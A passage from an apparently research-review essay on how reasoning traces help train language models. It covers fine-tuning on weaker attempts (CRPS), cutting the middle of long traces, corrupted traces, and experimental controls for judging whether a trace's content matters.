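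Liu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on 30,000 solutions from each of several versions and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| New solutions, with selected weaker attempts (CRPS) | 50.4 |
| New solutions, with random weaker attempts | 48.3 |
| Successful search results, copied unchanged | 47.7 |
| New solutions, from successful attempts only | 47.5 |

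CRPS beat imitation of successes by 2.7 points, and even 590,000 successful solutions brought the model only to 48.3%. But imitation also leaves out the stronger model's rewriting, so a better control is the version in which the stronger model writes new solutions from successes alone. Adding a weaker attempt raised accuracy by 2.9 points over this control, and most of that gain depended on choosing the attempt well. Removing the contrast between attempts also lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with LLaMA3-8B and 2.2 with Mistral-7B, so the benefit is probably real.

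This supports reading failed attempts more strongly than the rater experiment supports imitating traces. It still does not isolate the effect of the reasoning steps, because Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-5 mini with the weaker attempt's final answer but without its reasoning. They also did not pair a success with a failure from another problem.

### How much of a trace a student needs

A relevant trace can still contain a lot that a student model does not need. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, removed the middle of long traces, about 20% of all tokens, and fine-tuned models on what remained. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks in mathematics and science.

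| Student | Full trace (%) | Beginning only (%) | End only (%) | Beginning and end (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

The beginning of a trace usually sets up the problem and the end reaches an answer, while the middle often contains repeated checks and abandoned approaches. Removing the middle did no harm in these tests, but it is less certain that it helped. Nearly all of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain came from AIME 2024, where the scores are consistent with four more correct attempts out of 90.

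The result depends on how the trace is shortened. When Hwang and colleagues instead kept a random selection of steps, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 70.9%, below its result with the full trace. With traces condensed by another language model, it scored 60.1%. The order and wording of a trace evidently affect how well a student learns by imitating it.

The researchers also excluded the middle 20% of each attempt from the GRPO update but kept it in the model's context. Qwen3-1.7B then averaged 52.4%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary GRPO. So a fixed fifth of the tokens can be excluded from the update with no apparent loss in performance, even though nobody has checked which steps mattered.

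Cutting the middle from traces would be risky when they are used to find mistakes in optimization. An abandoned approach may be useless to imitate but still show where the model wastes effort. In a failed attempt, the decisive error may also occur in the middle, as it did at the sixth action in the Thunderbird example.

### Imitating a trace or reading it for a correction

A student that imitates swapped traces can learn their format and use the extra computation while ignoring their content about the maze. A rule extractor cannot ignore that content, because its output depends on how it interprets the text. Given a search of the wrong maze, it might warn the model about walls that do not exist. The success of corrupted traces in imitation training therefore does not refute the claim that reading a trace can help an optimizer find a correction. Misleading content can do damage when a model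 reads it, as Wang, Shi and colleagues found when they increased the share of invalid notes.

Zhang and colleagues also used their traces in this second way. They had a language model read samples of the traces and rewrite the rating guidelines, adding a procedure and more specific descriptions of each score. With the new guidelines, the average tau of four commercial models rose from 0.316 to 0.361. On three tasks, they also tried explanations that a model wrote after seeing the human rating, which produced about half of the average gain. Text can evidently help improve a prompt even if it does not record how anyone reached the answer. They did not test guidelines rewritten from the texts and ratings alone, so the experiment does not show how much either kind of explanation added.

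In the maze experiments, adding irrelevant traces produced a 73-point gain over training on paths alone, so a gain over answer-only training does not by itself prove that the content of a trace mattered. This limits what can be concluded from the comparison of trained raters and from self-distillation tests that don't include an unrelated solution as a control. A suitable control for the raters would swap traces between stories with the same human rating. This would preserve the format, approximate length and usual vocabulary for that score, and remove only the reasoning about the particular story.

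Experimenters can also corrupt the trace and the answer separately. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) includes wrong traces with right answers, right traces with wrong answers, and examples where both are wrong. It also varies the type of error, whether the error enters at the first or last equation, and the share of corrupted examples, giving 361 training configurations. A similar test of a rule extractor would corrupt one known step in a failed trace, keep the answer fixed, and check whether the extracted rule changes and whether it still helps on new inputs.
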